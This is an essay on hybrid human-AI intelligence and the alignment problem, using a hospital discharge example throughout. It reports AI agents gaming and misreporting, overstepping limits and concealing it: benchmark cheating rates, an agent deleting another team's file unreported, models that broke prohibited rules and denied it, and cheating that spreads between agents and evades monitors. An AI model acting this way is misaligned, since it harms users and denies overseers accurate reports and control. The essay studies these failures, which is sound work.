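# Hybrid intelligence and the human-AI alignment problem

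## What hybrid intelligence and the alignment problem are

Hybrid intelligence is the combination of human and machine reasoning in one system, meant to reach goals that neither could reach alone. Its advocates want machines to strengthen human thinking and people to stay involved in the work, rather than machines that do without people. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems act according to people's intentions or values, which includes the question of which people. Two papers published two months apart in the spring of 1960 anticipated both subjects. The two subjects are connected because a system made of a person and a machine can also pursue the wrong goals.

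### Two definitions

Two definitions of hybrid intelligence recur in the literature, and the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) presents both. One comes from Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), a large group based mostly at Dutch universities. In *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, they define it as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments what people can do without replacing them, so that people and machines together can make good decisions, act appropriately and reach goals that neither could reach alone. They add that such a system must take into account human expertise and intentions, along with ethical, legal and societal considerations.

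The other comes from researchers in business information systems at Kassel and St. Gallen. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, describe an ability to achieve complex goals by joining human and artificial intelligence, with better results than each could get separately and with steady improvement because the two learn from each other. They draw three criteria from this:

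- **Collective work.** What each member does depends on what the other does.
- **Superior results.** The whole performs a task as no member, human or artificial, could have performed it without the other.
- **Continuous learning.** The whole improves over time and so does each part, which means that an evaluator has to measure the learning of the person and of the machine as well as the joint output.

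A research center at Aarhus adopted these criteria because it thought researchers had often defined the term loosely. Aarhus University's *Hybrid Intelligence* defines the first criterion more precisely as person and machine working together toward a system-level goal, though individual members may have sub-goals that differ from it.

That addition matters for alignment. Akata and colleagues write of teams that pursue "shared goals". Dellermann and colleagues allow the members' goals to diverge, as when a person teaches a game-playing program by using adversarial tactics against it. The two have opposing goals in the game, and the program improves because of this. A companion paper, *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021), sorts the partners' goals into common, adversarial and independent ones. By one of the two standard definitions, then, a system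 can count as hybrid intelligence even when its members pursue different goals. The definition does not settle whether the system as a whole pursues a good goal.

Combining people and machines is promising because they have different strengths. Dellermann and colleagues credit people with intuition, empathy, creativity and common sense, and with handling "broken-leg" cases, in which an expert knows an unusual fact that makes the normal statistics useless. Machines weigh many factors consistently and find patterns in large amounts of data. This comparison dates from 2019, and people's advantage in several of the areas credited to them is much less certain now.

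A radiologist who reads chest scans with software that marks suspicious spots is a good test of the three criteria. (Dellermann and colleagues mention a similar pair, a physician who uses an AI's predictions from CT scans.) The pair easily meets the criterion of collective work, because the doctor looks harder where the marks are and the final report depends on both doctor and software. The pair as a whole also has a goal, the right diagnosis, which is broader than the software's target of reproducing the labels in its training data.

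Superior results are harder to achieve. The human and the AI together must do better than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among 100 scans that contain a tumor, the radiologist alone finds 80 and the software alone finds 88. If together they find 93 with no more false alarms, the pair meets the standard. If together they find 85, the pair fails because the software alone would have found three more, even though the hospital finds five more tumors than before and the seller can truthfully advertise that gain.

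An ordinary product may well fail the mutual learning criterion. If the manufacturer fixed the model before selling it, the radiologist's corrections go only into the patient's file. She may learn from the software's marks, but the software doesn't change. For the pair to meet the criterion, the manufacturer would have to feed her corrections back into training, and she would have to become a better reader too. So a pair with excellent results can fall short of the definition by Dellermann and colleagues. The definition by Akata and colleagues has no learning clause, although they treat adaptation as one of the field's main challenges. It requires instead that the system augment people and not replace them. A hospital that used the same software to dismiss half its radiologists might still meet all three of Dellermann and colleagues' criteria, but it would have trouble claiming to meet this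 requirement.

Even the standard examples fit the criteria loosely. Dellermann and colleagues point to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which first learned from the moves of expert players and later played moves that changed how professionals play. Humans and machine learned from each other, but AlphaGo played its matches alone, so there was no human-machine team that could outperform its own members. Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, object that the learning criterion rules out too much. They argue that Teachable Machine, a program that lets a user train a classifier by giving it examples, would not qualify because the user learns nothing new. Yet the taxonomy by Dellermann and colleagues lists Teachable Machine among its seven real-world applications of hybrid intelligence. The three criteria seem to work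 better as design goals than as a test of which systems qualify.

### Where the idea stops

"Hybrid" also describes AI software that combines several techniques, such as fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth) and genetic algorithms (search by variation and selection). These systems don't include a person, so they are not hybrid intelligence in the sense used here. Collective intelligence usually refers to large groups of similar individuals, such as a crowd of people or a school of fish, whereas hybrid intelligence combines different kinds.

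Human-in-the-loop machine learning is closer to hybrid intelligence. The term covers any machine learning that uses people somewhere in the process, for instance to label pictures, tune settings or find errors. This mostly benefits the model rather than the people involved. Akata and colleagues say hybrid intelligence goes further by aiming for reciprocity between the human and the computer.

Intelligence augmentation means using technology to increase what a person can understand and solve. The technology need not learn or pursue anything, as when an accountant uses a spreadsheet. Hybrid intelligence has the same aim, but the machine also makes its own contributions and adapts to its partner. The distinction is not sharp. Akata and colleagues recommend viewing AI systems as "cognitive prostheses", which are tools, but on the same page they discuss what it would take to promote machines "from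 tools to partners".

Prakash and Mathewson define hybrid intelligence broadly, as the use of both human and machine intelligence to solve problems. They call a system hybrid if it draws on both at any point in its life cycle. A program that recognizes cats in photographs qualifies, because people collected the photographs and designed and debugged the model. They argue that all AI systems are therefore hybrid, except for "self-sufficient" AI that has needed no human help in development or use. In 2020 they could find no example of such AI. Even when one program designed another, the process still required data that came from people. They also discuss a scheduling assistant that began with human staff and gradually shifted more of the work to software. They would still call it hybrid if it came to run entirely by itself, because so much human effort went into building it.

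Prakash and Mathewson want developers to think about people at every stage, and they are right that systems that look fully automatic depend on human choices and labor. But their claim is too broad to be a useful definition. If an unsupervised system is hybrid because somebody once labeled its training pictures, the advice to build hybrid systems excludes almost nothing, and any statement about how hybrid systems behave becomes a statement about AI in general. The definition also drops the requirement of superior results, so a system that does worse than an unaided person could count as hybrid. Prakash and Mathewson concede that this breadth makes particular kinds of system hard to study, and they propose a scale based on how tightly the human and machine parts are coupled and which part dominates. This restores the lost distinction under another name, since "tightly coupled" now marks the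 systems that "hybrid" used to. For questions of alignment, the narrower sense is the useful one because it refers to a joint system, meaning the people and the AI working on a task, taken as one unit.

### From symbiosis to a research field

The idea of hybrid intelligence is much older than the name. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took his model from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He placed symbiosis between two existing arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", the operator supplies all the initiative and direction, and the equipment only extends the operator's reach or sight. In "humanly extended machines", engineers have automated whatever they could, and the remaining staff do the rest. The first resembles what people now call augmentation, and the second resembles much human-in-the-loop work.

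Licklider had a practical reason for wanting something in between. In 1957 he tracked his working time and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" went into preparing to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. A computer could take over that work, while people would set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years". The human role as goal-setter was provisional from the beginning, since Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most of its tasks. He guessed that the period of partnership might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

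Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a single system that engineers should redesign as a whole. He described this approach in a 1962 report and a condensed version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963). One of his examples was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies passages from old drafts. Easier copying changes how a person drafts, and easier drafting lets the person hold more complicated trains of thought, so a small change in one part affects the rest of the system. The person was still the only part of Engelbart's system that had purposes.

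Chess players later teamed up with chess programs, and Akata and colleagues count this "centaur" chess among the early successes of human-machine collaboration, along with work on negotiation and planning. *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* (Kamar, 2016) uses the term hybrid intelligence for AI systems that call on people to make up for what the systems do poorly. Ece Kamar, at Microsoft Research, described CrowdSynth, which she and her coworkers tested on Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify images of celestial objects. For each image, CrowdSynth combined automated analysis with the volunteers' answers and weighed the expected value of one more human opinion against its cost. It matched the best accuracy of the original project with 47 percent of the workers.

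In that design, the machine uses the person sparingly, as a resource. Under later definitions, this is human-in-the-loop learning. Kamar recognized the limitation and proposed that in the longer term designers should treat people as partners, like the driver of a semi-autonomous car, who takes an active part in driving without waiting to be asked.

In 2019 the Dutch Research Council funded a consortium of six universities, led by Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam, to set up the Hybrid Intelligence Centre. Universiteit Leiden's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) puts the sum at 19 million euros, while Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* gives 20 million over ten years. Catholijn Jonker, one of the applicants, compared the intended partnership to a shepherd and a dog that makes the shepherd better at herding sheep, a comparison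 in which the shepherd still decides where the flock goes.

The Dutch team also started a conference series on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI). According to VU Amsterdam, it was held first in Amsterdam, then in Munich, Malmö and Pisa. The fifth edition was in Brussels in July 2026, where Kramer, Oey and colleagues (2026) presented *Characterising HHAI as a Research Field*. They reviewed the papers from the first four years and found a mix of disciplines, with computer science still dominant.

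HCOMP, an older conference, has gone further and put alignment in its name. It began as a series on human computation and crowdsourcing, which involves giving small tasks to many people online. In 2026 it moved to ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, as the Conference on Human-AI Complementarity and Alignment. ACM's *Call for Participation* describes complementarity and alignment as the conference's "permanent core theme". The 2026 program also includes a workshop on whether "human-AI teaming" is a useful framework or an empty metaphor.

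### The alignment problem

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave the alignment problem its best-known early statement. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) considers machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the information to step in before they finish. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people actually want. A machine can do harm without malfunctioning, by pursuing exactly the goal it was given. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points at the cost of national survival if the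 rules for winning do not match what the country wants.

Later writers often quote the sentence about purpose by itself, as Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) do in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. This can obscure that Wiener saw the problem as one about the human and machine together, not only about the machine and its instructions. Just before that sentence, he predicts disastrous results wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" try to achieve a common purpose and communicate incompletely about what that purpose is. He calls the work of human and machine a "joint enterprise" and says one of its chief dangers is their difference in speed, because human criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. He compares this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls because no signal reports how the body is standing. Similarly, an operator may be able to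 switch a machine off but not know until too late that it should be done.

The alignment problem has a technical half and a normative half. The technical half is how to get a system to pursue a given goal and not something that merely resembles it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher whom Gabriel and Ghazavi quote, describes the failure as giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". The phrase "our own" does not specify whose goals those are. The normative half is which goal the system should pursue, and whose. Gabriel and Ghazavi ask which values belong in AI systems and who has the right to decide, given that people hold competing ideas of what is good. They note that most technical discussion deals with one person and one AI agent, where the normative question nearly disappears because one person's wishes can settle it. They call for attention to social alignment as well,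 which has to take many people into account at once. Their examples of failure include diagnostic tools in health care that have tended to work poorly for women and for non-white patients.

Both halves of the problem arise in radiology. If the software has learned to reproduce what earlier doctors wrote, including their mistakes, it pursues an imitation of the intended goal. That is a technical failure, and better data may fix it. How many healthy people a hospital should call back for a biopsy to catch one more tumor is a normative question. Data can show how many tumors each setting of the software would catch and how many healthy people it would call back, but somebody still has to decide which trade-off is acceptable. Technical success can even make matters worse when the goal is bad, because the system will pursue that goal more precisely.

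A principal is a person or organization whose goals a system is supposed to serve. The term comes from law and economics, where an agent acts on a principal's behalf. When someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter, the principal is easy to identify. In the reading room, both the radiologist and the hospital that bought the software have a claim to be the principal. The manufacturer may have chosen the threshold at which the software marks a spot, and its commercial aims can influence that choice. The patient is affected by all these choices but doesn't operate any part of the system.

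## The argument that alignment is a design question about joint systems

Some advocates of hybrid intelligence think it makes the alignment problem easier to solve, because a person working alongside a machine can correct its goals. Jacob Sherson, the founding director of the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus, took this position in a February 2021 talk, *Hybrid Intelligence: First Rate Humans, Not Second Class Robots*. He described a trend in AI toward more and more autonomous machines. Developers first put the human "on the loop", where the person only verifies the machine's result, and then hope to do without the person altogether. Sherson saw two main problems with this trend. One is value alignment, since people often can't express or agree on the preferences the machine should satisfy. The other is deskilling, the loss of human skill that often accompanies better algorithms.

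The other trend is hybrid intelligence, which Sherson cautiously said may overcome both problems. The problems are connected because a person who has lost the skill to judge a case also can't correct a machine's goals.

### The argument in four steps

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot fully state their values in advance, and they do not agree on them. So nobody can give a machine a complete and correct goal before it starts work.
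2. Benefit and harm arise from what people and machine do together. A test of the machine alone therefore can't show whether the results will be good.
3. A person who stays a working part of the system can supply values as cases arise, including cases that nobody foresaw.
4. Therefore, the thing to design and to judge is the joint system.

A hospital might want software to decide when patients may go home. The staff might start with a rule to discharge everyone with a low risk of coming back. Then they add an exception for people who live alone, and later another for people who live alone but have a neighbor with a key. The staff think of each exception only when a patient brings it up. People are much better at recognizing what matters in a case than at listing it beforehand, and the argument relies on this difference.

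One answer is that nobody has to list human values, because machines can learn them by watching people. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes methods of this kind. They weaken the first premise, although a record of past decisions may not settle a new kind of case. Disagreement is harder to deal with, because a doctor can supply her own values case by case without reconciling them with the patient's or the hospital's. The argument therefore helps more with values that are unstated than with values people disagree about.

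The claim that harm arises jointly has some direct support. MIT researchers reported in November 2026 that even the most capable AI assistant won't improve a person's accuracy if the person doesn't realize that the AI is telling them something they already know. This misunderstanding can also make the team perform worse, according to the WebWire press release *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

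A calculation with invented numbers shows one way this could happen. Suppose that one in five patients with an illness relapses at home, odds of 1 to 4. A patient has a blood test result three times as common among those who relapse, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43 percent chance. The AI has read the same blood test and warns of a raised risk. If the doctor takes the warning for new evidence of the same strength, she triples the odds again to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. If her policy is to keep patients who are more likely than not to relapse, she now keeps one her policy would have sent home, even though she and the AI both read the test accurately.

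Several researchers therefore study the team as a whole. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) treats a human-AI team as one "joint cognitive system" with two agents that process information. Di Berardino (2026), in *When humans and agents form a collective*, states the rule that a property engineers build into the artificial part of a team does not by itself establish the same property in the team. For example, a hospital ward may be unsafe even if its AI passes its safety tests. The rule leaves open whether a ward can be safe with an AI that fails them.

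The third premise depends on the machine as well as the person, because people can supply values only in cases that reach them. Rathnayake (2026), in *Toward Collaborative AI*, reviewed AI agents in six areas, including health care, finance and software engineering, and found that in all of them the agents carry out tasks competently but often struggle to determine when to pause, change strategy or involve a human. An agent that doesn't recognize an unusual case will handle it as a routine one, and the person who could have said what mattered never hears of it. Rathnayake considers agents that can make these judgments a realistic near-term research goal, but current designs have not reached it.

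This conclusion is now fairly common among researchers who study human-AI teams. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) write that the main challenge is now how to structure collaboration between people and AI on critical decisions, rather than whether it will happen. Their standard of success is complementarity, which means that the team does better than either member alone. This is a weaker standard than alignment because a team can meet it while pursuing a bad goal.

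### What four research challenges would contribute

Akata and colleagues name four challenges in building hybrid intelligence: making it collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. They proposed these as a research agenda for AI in general, but each would contribute to alignment.

Akata and colleagues think a machine needs a theory of mind to collaborate, which is a model of what people believe and want. It should also model what people believe about the machine itself. A machine with a good model of its partner's goals could notice when an instruction doesn't serve them. Akata and colleagues also want machines to counteract human weaknesses such as confirmation bias, short-term thinking and favoritism toward one's own group. So in their view, an aligned machine should sometimes push back instead of obeying. They also suggest that machines use what they know about human social behavior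 to help people cooperate better. This is risky, because a machine that can do this can also steer someone toward a goal she would have rejected.

Adaptive systems keep learning during use. Preferences and teams change, so a machine that fits its partners today may not fit them next year. Bidirectional alignment is the view that people should adapt to AI as well. Akata and colleagues acknowledge a tension with safety, since a system that keeps learning can learn the wrong thing. They suggest limiting what the system may learn, for instance through explicit rules or penalties in the function it optimizes. They also want the system to record its own changes so that people can trace why it made a given decision at a given time. Without such a record, a hospital that approved a discharge assistant in January could not tell whether the approval still applied in June.

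The agenda comes closest to the argument's third premise in its discussion of responsibility. Much work on machine ethics tries to settle the ethics beforehand, for instance by translating a moral theory into a program. Akata and colleagues describe an alternative in which users express their norms and values to the system while it is running, and ethical decisions emerge from the interaction between human and machine. Their reason is that the right way to support a person depends heavily on context, particularly with personal and intimate technologies.

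One of their own scenarios shows both the appeal and the limits of letting users express norms at runtime. A robot dog accompanies a teenager with leukemia through long hospital stays. It answers simple questions about diet and the daily schedule, passes medical questions to suitable staff, monitors her mood and advises the specialists about it. Suppose she tells the dog not to report when she is frightened. No designer could have known in advance that she would want this, but a system that accepts norms at runtime can respect her wish. However, her doctors may need to know, and her parents may believe they have a right to. The interaction will produce some decision, but that is no evidence that the decision is good. Norms expressed at runtime work best when the user is the one who bears the consequences, which is not the case for a doctor who uses discharge software.

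Explanations let people see what they would need to correct. Akata and colleagues note that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. If a doctor learns that the software recommended discharging a patient rather than keeping her one more night because of her blood values, the doctor can see that the software did not take the patient's home into account. Akata and colleagues also report that studies consistently find that explanations increase both users' trust and their ability to tell whether a decision is accurate. Only the second effect is clearly good for alignment. An explanation can sound convincing without describing how the system actually reached its decision, and it then increases trust without giving the person real control.

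### One discharge under three designs

In a hypothetical case, a 79-year-old woman is in hospital on a Friday afternoon, recovering from pneumonia. The hospital's model puts her chance of readmission within 30 days at 8 percent, and the hospital discharges patients below 10 percent. She lives alone, and her daughter, who usually looks after her, is away until Monday. The daughter's absence is not in the file.

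In the first design, the AI decides. It compares her predicted readmission risk of 8 percent with the limit of 10 percent and discharges her. People supplied all the values in this decision months earlier, when they chose readmission as the thing to predict and 10 percent as the limit. The design treats patients with the same data the same way, and anyone can inspect the limit and argue about it. But it depends entirely on values people stated in advance, so if she falls in her kitchen on Saturday and a neighbor looks after her, the discharge still counts as a success because she was not readmitted.

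In the second design, a doctor sees the recommendation and the 8 percent on a screen and clicks to accept or reject. She could supply the missing value judgment, but only as a veto, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to ask about the daughter. If she has 40 such screens to review, she'll probably accept most of them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a well-known problem in this arrangement. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton who promotes hybrid intelligence to businesses, lists overreliance on algorithms as a common pitfall and recommends human oversight as the solution. This design already has human oversight, but so far it has mainly made the doctor responsible for a decision based on the same information as before.

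In the third design, the human and the AI reason together. The AI gives its estimate, lists the blood values that produced it, and notes that it has no information about care at home. The doctor asks the patient, who mentions her daughter and adds that she can hardly sleep on the ward and badly wants her own bed. The AI then finds that a nurse could visit on Saturday and Sunday. Doctor and patient choose discharge with visits, which neither of the other designs offered. The patient's wish to sleep at home also influenced the decision, without anyone having to anticipate it. This process takes perhaps 15 minutes, compared with seconds for a click, and it works only if the AI flags what information it lacks, an ability Rathnayake found lacking. It also doesn't take into account the interests of the next patient, who is waiting in the emergency room for the bed.

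A hospital can use different designs for different decisions. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes giving AI an autonomous, collaborative or adversarial role, depending on a task's risk and complexity. An adversarial AI might argue against a doctor's decision to discharge a patient. A hospital could let software release young patients after minor surgery and save the long conversation for people like the woman with pneumonia. The hospital would still have to sort the patients, and if it used software to do so, a mistake could deny the conversation to patients who need it.

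### How to measure the alignment of a joint system

To judge the joint system, people need a score that measures more than the AI's accuracy. In November 2026, the journal *National Science Review* announced a proposal to rate human-AI teams by a team utility based on task performance, mental alignment and human engagement. Other recent work suggests how an evaluator could measure each of the three.

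Most studies of performance compare people working alone with people working with AI. The difference doesn't reveal where the gain came from, because a person who simply copies a better AI's answers will also improve. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tries to isolate the gain that comes from the joint process itself and that neither the human's nor the AI's contribution can explain. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

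P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success, and someone one unit below it has a 27 percent chance. The study's model also accounts for what the AI can do alone. If doctors in a hospital turn to the AI mostly for the hard cases, a raw comparison would make the team look worse than it is.

Mental alignment could mean several things. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* distinguishes shared knowledge of the task from knowledge of one's teammates and their beliefs. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) separates three levels. Contextual alignment means the partners understand each other well enough to begin, radial alignment means they agree on what counts as progress toward finishing the task, and angular alignment concerns which path they take. In the discharge case, the doctor and the AI might mean different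 things by "safe at home", which is a contextual failure. Or they might agree that the patient should leave once she has support but differ on whether to arrange visits or wait for the daughter, which is an angular failure.

All of these levels describe agreement between the partners. A doctor and an AI that both aim to empty beds as fast as possible would be in perfect mental alignment, even though this would harm the patient. Conflicts between different people's goals need a separate measure, such as whether patients and their families endorse the decisions afterwards.

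*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) offers a five-step scale for engagement and applies it to conversations between people and AI. The scale runs from the AI handling the task alone to the AI being unable to function without continuous human involvement. The first discharge design belongs at the AI-only end, the one with the approval click would count as minimal human input, and the one in which doctor and AI reason together would count as equal partnership. However, the scale defines equal partnership as one that outperforms either partner alone. A transcript can show that both partners contributed equally, but it usually can't show that they did better together than either would have done alone.

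An evaluator can't decide from data alone how to combine the three scores. Suppose the evaluator averages them, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A team with 0.6 for performance and 0.9 for both mental alignment and engagement gets 0.8. A team with 0.9 for performance and 0.6 for the other two gets 0.7. The first team ranks higher although it makes worse decisions about patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether human engagement is valuable in itself or only as a means to decisions that are better and more aligned. The argument for joint systems needs only the claim that engagement is a means, and on that view an evaluator shouldn't let engagement make up for bad results.

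All these measures require a team that is already at work. Metzger (2026), in *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration*, wants a measure that is available earlier. He writes about software teams and separates collaboration, which one can observe only while the team works, from alignment, which one can assess beforehand from an agent's specifications, prompts and constraints. He takes five criteria from research on human-computer interaction:

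- It is clear what input the agent needs.
- It is clear when the agent may act alone and when it must consult a human.
- The agent's tasks and responsibilities are easy to identify.
- People can easily isolate and understand the agent's errors.
- It is clear when, how and why the agent should involve a human.

Metzger's position paper reports no results, and he plans to test whether high scores predict good collaboration. The criteria would take little effort to apply to a discharge assistant before it is used with patients. But a specification describes only what the agent is supposed to do, and an agent with perfect instructions to consult the doctor may still not do so.

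### The objection that the machine must be aligned first

The main rival view, which has supporters within the field, is that the machine itself has to be aligned before any teamwork can help. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* calls value alignment a prerequisite for meaningful relationships between people and artificial agents, arguing that people can more easily predict and interpret an AI whose values resemble their own.

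A stronger reason is that a joint system inherits the faults of its parts. Suppose the discharge assistant must confirm a nurse's visit before it can close the case, and it enters "confirmed" without contacting the nursing service. The doctor and the patient may then reason well together and still agree to a discharge that leaves the patient home alone. People can supply values as cases arise only if they know the facts, and in a hybrid system many of the facts come from the machine.

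Current AI models do behave like this. Reward hacking means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the task properly. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with a test of how often AI agents do this in ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Some of the results for the 20 models were:

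| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
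| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the exact order of the best models means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter expressed the rival view when he told TechCrunch, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

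Asking a model whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. It defined cheating as any action that was outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited, and it did not prompt the models to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Misunderstanding the rules does not explain every case. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

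Such behavior also occurs outside tests of this kind. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. A list of known cases can't show how common they are, but it does show that the problem sometimes includes concealment, which is especially damaging to a design that relies on people and machines informing each other.

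### How far checking the machine answers the objection

Defenders of the joint-systems argument can reply that checking the AI assistant is part of designing the joint system. In a well-designed ward, the nursing service would send its own confirmation, the assistant would be unable to edit the log, and there would be limits on what it could do without a person. Many hospitals already apply similar checks to people, requiring two signatures for strong painkillers rather than relying on proof that every nurse is honest. If an assistant cheats in 4 percent of cases and an independent check catches nine out of ten of these, cheating goes undetected in only 0.4 percent of all cases.

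Designing a joint system also includes choosing the machine. A hospital could use Gray Swan's table to avoid the models at the bottom, and this might do more for its patients than any amount of teamwork training. In this sense, testing the machine alone is part of designing the joint system.

Experiments with teams of AI agents support one part of this reply and weaken another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with automatic checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated,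 compared with 2 percent of the others.

These results count against the view that developers can align the machine first and deal with the team later. The same model was honest in one arrangement and dishonest in another, so testing a single agent would have made it seem safer than it was. This matches what the argument's second premise predicts, although Vaid's teams contained no people.

But Vaid also found that rejecting a cheat gave little protection. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A hospital that catches its assistant inventing a confirmation would therefore have to correct that case and also keep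 the invented confirmation away from other agents that might imitate it. Few people would have thought of this further design measure before the experiment.

The figure of nine out of ten caught is also optimistic if the machine's cheating depends on what the check can see. AISI used an automated monitor that read each model's full record of reasoning and actions. It improved the monitor several times and still treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI also warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect. If a person does the check, they must also remain skilled enough to do it, and deskilling threatens this.

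The reply succeeds where someone can easily verify the machine's work without relying on the machine, as when a clerk phones the nursing service to ask about Saturday's visit. For such tasks the machine doesn't have to be fully aligned first, only reliable enough for the checks to catch most of what goes wrong. The reply is much weaker where the person needs the machine because she can't judge the matter herself. She has no independent way to verify that a particular patient's risk is 8 percent. The hospital can follow a few thousand patients with that score and count how many return within 30 days. That would expose an unintended error in the model, but not a machine that reports accurately in most cases and distorts its estimate in a few where a discharge helps it meet a target. For such work, the rival view is right that the joint system can be no more trustworthy than the machine inside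 it.

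## The view that people and AI should adapt to each other

Bidirectional alignment is the view that developers should fit AI to people and that people should also learn to understand, criticize and adapt to AI. If the thing to align is the joint system, this view holds that people and AI work out its goals by adapting to each other over months or years of use, rather than starting with goals set beforehand.

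### The two directions

The term "bidirectional human-AI alignment" comes from *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning, most of them published between January 2019 and January 2024. The latest version, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It uses the same review to argue that researchers should define alignment explicitly and treat it as a two-way relationship that changes over time.

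They object that alignment research, especially in machine learning and philosophy, often treats the problem as static and one-way, with developers finding out what people value and building it into the AI once. This ignores how people's goals change while they use AI, partly because they use it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) make a similar criticism in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*. As a society comes to care more about the environment, for example, a system built on an older ranking of values may start to make wrong decisions in cases it used to get right. They add that behavior shapes values as well as the other way round, so a system that changes what people do may eventually change what they care about.

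The charge accurately describes the mathematics of the standard training methods. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that these methods represent a person's preferences by a single unchanging reward function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. But people's standards can change within a single project. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes earlier research on "criteria drift", in which users change their standards as they work with a model's outputs. A doctor who reviews 50 AI-written discharge letters may realize only at the thirtieth that she wants each letter to mention who will be at home.

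The first direction, aligning AI to humans, covers the familiar work of collecting people's values, training AI on them and testing the result. Shen and colleagues include in "humans" both the system's users and people who never use it but may be affected by it.

In Shen and colleagues' framework, the second direction, aligning humans to AI, includes courses in AI literacy, explanations of AI outputs, audits of systems in use, and ways of adjusting one's trust to a system's actual record. A doctor who works with a discharge assistant would learn that it handles blood values well but has little information about patients' homes, and she would check its advice accordingly. She might also decide not to use it for some patients, since the framework includes selective adoption. People don't have to adopt the machine's goals, so she would not have to accept that a good discharge is one without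 a readmission in 30 days.

However, Shen and colleagues use "adapt" to cover both skills that people would choose to acquire and changes that happen to them whether or not anyone has judged those changes to be good. Under the same heading, they list studies of how AI affects workplaces, social norms and people's acceptance of AI. The definition is also less symmetrical than the name suggests, because "align" has a different meaning in each direction. An aligned AI acts on people's values, while an aligned person understands the AI.

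### A training method for mutual adaptation

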